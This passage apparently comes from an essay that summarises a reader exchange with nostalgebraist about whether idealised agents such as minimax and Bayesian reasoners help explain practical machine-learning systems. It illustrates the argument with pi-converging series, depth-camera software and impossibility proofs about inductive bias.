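One reader replied with the example of minimax, which examines every possible continuation of a chess game to the end. Minimax is far too slow to use, but searching a few moves ahead and then estimating who is winning is a decent way to play. nostalgebraist responded that one can approximate the same ideal in many ways, and that one can't tell from the ideal which of them will work. For example, the series 4 − 4/3 + 4/5 − 4/7 + … and 3 + 4/(2×3×4) − 4/(4×5×6) + … both converge to π, but after ten terms the first gives 3.04 and the second gives 3.142.

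Other readers mentioned automated searches for good network designs, which do sample from a large space of strategies. Nostalgebraist answered that practice usually comes before theory, and that neural networks did not come from Bayesian first principles. Readers also mentioned agents with reflective oracles, which are optimal even among equally capable agents. Nostalgebraist had not known how relevant the results on reflective oracles were, but replied that they explain why an ideal agent is well designed, not whether a real robot is.

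A better reply came from a reader who described software that estimates how a depth camera is moving. The exact problem is very hard, but it takes little computation to solve if one assumes that successive scans differ mainly by simple transformations, such as shifts and rotations. When the software fails, its engineers have a list of assumptions to check and can look for scans that break them.

Theorems about learning can serve the same purpose when a network fails after a distribution shift. An engineer can ask whether the model class contained a solution, whether the data identified it, and whether any feedback arrived after the shift. But nostalgebraist is right that the answers don't predict which solution training will return. Predicting that requires a theory of the training method itself, like the proof that gradient descent favours a shortcut over XOR.

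The objection doesn't affect impossibility proofs, because they hold for each practical strategy separately. For instance, the proof about two worlds with identical training data applies to a deep network as much as to an ideal Bayesian agent. A network whose inductive bias favours shape will do well in the world where shape determines the label and badly in the one where colour does.
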